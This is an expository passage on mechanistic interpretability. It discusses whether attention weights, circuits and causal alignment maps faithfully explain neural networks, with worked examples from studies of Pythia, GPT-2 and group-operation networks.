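Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets their conditions of agreement and validity. Attention weights often fail on agreement because a higher weight does not reliably predict a larger effect, even though the network uses the weights to compute its output. The complaint about weights that no network would produce concerns validity, because training had not prepared the networks for such weights.

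Even when every number in the calculation is known, which token was more important depends on what "important" means. If two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, the output is 0.59, with 0.09 coming from the first token and 0.5 from the second. Deleting the first token gives the second all the weight and raises the output to 5, a change of 4.41. Deleting the second lowers the output to 0.1, a change of 0.49. The first token contributes less but has the larger effect when removed, because it was taking weight away from the second. A heat map that shades the first token darker therefore ranks the tokens correctly by the effect of deleting them, but not by their contribution to the output.

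Attention weights can support several kinds of claim, but most need further evidence. The weights alone are enough to say that a token's value had a weight of 0.9 in a particular average. Saying how much the token contributed requires multiplying the weight by the value and accounting for what later layers do with the result. A claim about a word, rather than the vector at its position, also requires evidence that earlier layers have not mixed in information from other positions. A claim about what would happen without the word requires removing it and running the network again.

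Designers can make attention weights a better guide to what drives the output. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which only a small part of the input determines the right answer, so attention has a definite part to pick out. Ordinary training sometimes produced accurate networks with misleading attention, and methods that concentrate attention on fewer parts helped. In the strictest designs, the network selects a few words and calculates its answer from those alone. The other words cannot contribute to the answer directly, but they may still influence which words the network selects.

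The same caution applies to images, such as the maps of CRATE's attention weights in which foreground objects stood out. To find out whether CRATE's output depended on the object, someone would have to change the object, leave the background alone, and see whether the output changed.

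## Whether a network has one correct explanation

A successful intervention may not show how a network works, because several explanations can predict the same result. If nobody had tested Drori's pronoun circuits on sentences about two people of the same gender, researchers would have had several incompatible circuits and no reason to prefer any of them.

When incompatible explanations pass the same tests, the tests support only what the explanations have in common. Suppose a network adds $x$, $y$ and $z$. One explanation is that it adds $x$ and $y$ first, and another is that it adds $y$ and $z$ first. If both pass the tests, people may reasonably believe that the network works in two steps. They still don't know which numbers it adds first, so neither explanation has made that part of the calculation transparent.

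Explanations can differ without conflicting. An engineer can correctly describe the 6502 processor by its transistors or by its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. Two equally accurate networks can also need different explanations. One might add $x$ and $y$ first while the other adds $y$ and $z$ first, and each could still have a single correct explanation. The problem arises when one network, with one set of weights, fits incompatible explanations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and that a single algorithm can match several different parts of it.

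### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved something stronger. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated, then any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them one by one. This is true of texts and of digital images.
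- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, and for every possible output, there are some activations that would make the network give that output, whether or not any input produces them.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
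- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not very demanding. The second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random starting weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but in practice they seem able to produce every token.

The proof is easiest to follow for the network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone wants to show that it adds $y$ and $z$ first, regardless of how it actually computes the sum.

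1. Give a code to every set of activations that an input produces in some layer. The code is a list of numbers, chosen so that each number alone identifies the whole set. There are always enough numbers for this, because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not.
2. Let one number in the code stand for $y + z$. That number identifies the activations, and the activations identify the input, so anyone could work out $y + z$ from it.
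3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace this number with its value from (4, 5, 6). The result is a mixed code that no input produces. The proposed algorithm would now add 11 to 1 and output 12.
4. Nobody has yet decided which activations the mixed code stands for. Choose some unused activations that make the network output 12, and do the same for every other mixed code.

The network now passes every interchange intervention, but only because the map contains the algorithm's output for each one, like a lookup table. The same steps would show just as well that the network adds $x$ and $y$ first.

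A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their maps were neural networks, and maps with more layers could make more complicated matches. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a text that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then mentions that Kristi gave something away. It should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names reappear in the same order or the opposite one.

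The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, could not do this task even after full training. Yet with a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% for models of every size while their weights were still random. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

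One further test did expose the problem. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different people's names from the map's training sentences, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general procedure.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations that researchers already use. This makes the test more informative, because an untrained network no longer passes it. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end.

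Geiger and colleagues list other evidence for linear maps. Researchers have used these maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else in language models. Such variables can also help predict what a model will do on a new version of a task, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly.

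Most researchers, however, search with linear maps, so they would be unlikely to find such a variable if it existed. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, do store some information nonlinearly. In one case, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Using only linear maps assumes that a network stores each variable along fixed directions, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because of the Pythia results, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They also found linear maps that scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task themselves.

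The difficulty of training a map is not a reliable protection against false matches. Geiger and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the complicated maps were hard to learn, but in the experiments on small networks, this was true for only one of the three algorithms. The maps' accuracy stayed near 50% for that algorithm and was close to 100% for the other two.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. It starts from the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model writes "is" after a man and "are" after a woman.

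Here is a simplified version. Suppose that the model's activations at the subject of a sentence are two numbers, $g$ and $n$. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second determines the verb, which is "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is". Now take the linear map

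$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g$$

and let $u$ stand for gender. The man has $u = -1$ and $v = 0$, and the woman has $u = 1$ and $v = -2$. Inserting the woman's $u$ into the man's run while keeping $v = 0$ gives $g = 1$ and $n = v + g = 1$, so the model writes "are". The opposite exchange gives $n = -3$, and the model writes "is". Both results fit the absurd hypothesis, although gender has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally. The map has tied $g$ to $n$, so that anyone who changes $u$ changes both.

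The researchers found such a variable in a real model, Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation of this kind also exists.

The hypothesis about gender was implausible, but a false match can also support a plausible one. Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model, can add two-digit numbers, and researchers had suspected that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, where there is a one to carry, with its value in 18 + 11, where there isn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible maps found one that behaved as expected, but removing the two dimensions they used lowered the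 model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model might have made up for the loss, but it probably did not need the variable to add.

In the false cases, the normal activations all lay in a region where the intervention changed nothing. For a real connection, between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the normal activations already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. Checking where these activations lie, or removing the supposed variable, can therefore reveal a false match that interchange interventions miss.

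### More than 15,000 ways to find a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits don't have to propose an algorithm first, but they still make other choices, such as how to ablate a component and how to measure the damage. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much these choices matter for explanations that companies might give to regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assesses the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. These provisions do not require circuits, but Mahale considers circuits an obvious source of evidence. If circuits are used this way, two competent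 analysts who examine the same system should file compatible accounts.

Mahale tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, varying seven choices and taking every option from published software. One option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of which layers were most important and how widely the circuit was spread over the network.

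The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that many components, mainly in early layers, produce the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a few components, mainly in late layers, produce it. Two settings chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, some with 10 of the model's 32,491 connections and others with 10,000. A short list of the most important connections need not contradict a long one, even if the program describes them differently. The table shows how often two settings disagree under stricter comparisons, and how often random circuits do.

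| Comparison | Circuits found by the software | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% | not reported |
| Circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Circuits of equal size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Mahale explains that the circuits look worse than random ones in the first row because of a difference in size. A large random circuit touches every component, so all large random circuits lead to the same statement. At equal size, the software's circuits agree more often than random ones, which is evidence that its circuits contain real information about the model. About a quarter of the time, though, they still disagree on which layers matter most.

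Circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, and other researchers have found examples. Mahale checked for this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given how often each was right, so they were not simply different versions of one mechanism.

The result is less damaging to the causal standard than it may seem, because many of these circuits would fail a strict test. The smallest were right only about half the time, so an analyst who required a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour would reject them. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a circuit depends on the analyst's settings than it is that equally good explanations conflict. It also covers only one small model and one task.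 Mahale planned to repeat it on a Pythia model but had not yet done so.

Mahale proposes that a company should publish the range of settings it considers defensible and report what share of those settings leads to its statement. The statement would be acceptable only if that share met a fixed threshold of at least 80%. The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41.1%. This rule would stop a company from picking the settings that give the most convenient answer, and regulators would not have to decide which settings are best. But a statement that met the threshold could still be false, since all the methods could make the same mistake.

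### Rival accounts of the same networks

Researchers did resolve a disagreement about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of things that can be combined in pairs and undone, such as the possible shuffles of five cards. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as a single shuffle. There are 120 of these shuffles, so a network that learns to combine them has 14,400 possible input pairs. Modular addition, which Nanda and colleagues studied, is also a group operation.

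Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks turn each of the two shuffles into a matrix, which is a table of numbers. The network multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix of the combined shuffle, then compares the result with every possible answer. This extends the clock algorithm, because a rotation also corresponds to a matrix.

Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and the same kind of network but proposed a different algorithm. In their account, each neuron tests a simple property of the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the second card to the fourth place. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel; otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of the shuffles that don't move the card there.

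Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups of researchers had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Both had overlooked a small set of points that the matrices rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Shuffling the cards shuffles the points in the same way, which explains why a neuron that works with matrices also seems to follow the position of a card.

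Given the shuffles $x$ and $y$, one of these circuits scores a possible answer $z$ by

$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} r(b, b')\,(b \cdot M b'), \qquad r(b, b') = \mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot b - a \cdot b')$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ run over all the points, and $a$ is a list of numbers learned in training. $M$ is the matrix of the shuffle left after undoing $x$ and $y$ in $z$. If $z$ is the right answer, $M$ keeps every point where it is. Each pair of points has its own neuron.

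With three cards, the points are the corners of a triangle. A corner's product with itself is 1, and its product with another corner is −½. Suppose $a \cdot b$ is 1, 0 and −1 for the three corners. Then $r$ is 1 for the first and second corners, 2 for the first and third, 1 for the second and third, and zero for every other ordered pair. For the right answer, the product for each pair with nonzero $r$ is −½, so the score is ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. If an answer swaps the first and third corners, the product weighted by $r = 2$ becomes 1, and the score falls to −1. The other four wrong answers score either −1 or 0.5. The right answer scores highest because $r$ is zero wherever a corner is multiplied by itself, which would otherwise lower the score.

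This account also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Wu and colleagues point out that the first type can work with five points and so needs 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten points and so 100 neurons.

### Explanations as short proofs

Wu and colleagues also wanted a test that could show whether an account was complete. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that could not have been using the proposed algorithm, and the results were in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but their results were only weak evidence for it.

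They therefore used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy and lets the program run quickly, which keeps the proof short.

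For the group networks, the program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best, then an upper limit on how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must also be right. If the limit is 6, the program can't count that input, although the real network may still be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that the program can count.

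The explanation saves time because the idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so the program has to run that network only once to find the lead for all 14,400 pairs. There is also a quick way to find an upper limit on the difference between the two networks without running the real one on every pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards, and all were fully accurate. Trying every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the program based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to zero for most of the others. A program based on the account by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network.

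In many of the networks without a useful guarantee, Wu and colleagues found that $a$ varied across pairs of points or that some pairs had no neuron. Equally accurate networks trained in the same way therefore differed internally. An explanation that was correct for one could be wrong for another, and testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

A poor guarantee does not prove that an explanation is false. Stander and colleagues had described the neurons correctly, but their account was not specific enough for the program to use. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no strict rule for turning an informal explanation into a program, so a better program might have produced a better guarantee. Even when an explanation gives a good guarantee, another might do as well, but the guarantee does rule out the kind of map used in Sutter's theorem, which lists the answer to every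 intervention. Such a map would give no shortcut, because checking the list would take at least as long as running the network on every input.

### When two explanations are the same

Researchers can describe one algorithm in different words, so before deciding that two explanations conflict, they need to check that the explanations differ in more than wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their method applies this idea to a pair of networks without requiring anyone to write the explanations down.

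The method first makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, so the variants should all have the same explanation as the original. It then measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear formula can convert one's activations into the other's. The score is close to 1 if a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is, in which case the two networks probably share an explanation, and close to 0 if the variants are always more similar.

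Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with two different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The method can detect differences that accuracy does not show and indicate roughly how large they are.

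Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that circuits for this task are similar within each family but differ between the two. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Sun and Toneva also relied on published circuits to identify the unimportant parts when making the variants. If a circuit depends as much on the analyst's settings as Mahale found, the score may depend on them too.

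Their definition also helps identify what kind of disagreement there was about the group networks. Wu and colleagues show that a neuron's response to an input can fit Chughtai and colleagues' description without fitting Stander and colleagues', or vice versa, so the two explanations are different. They are still compatible, because some responses fit both, and Wu and colleagues prove that these are exactly the responses their own account describes.
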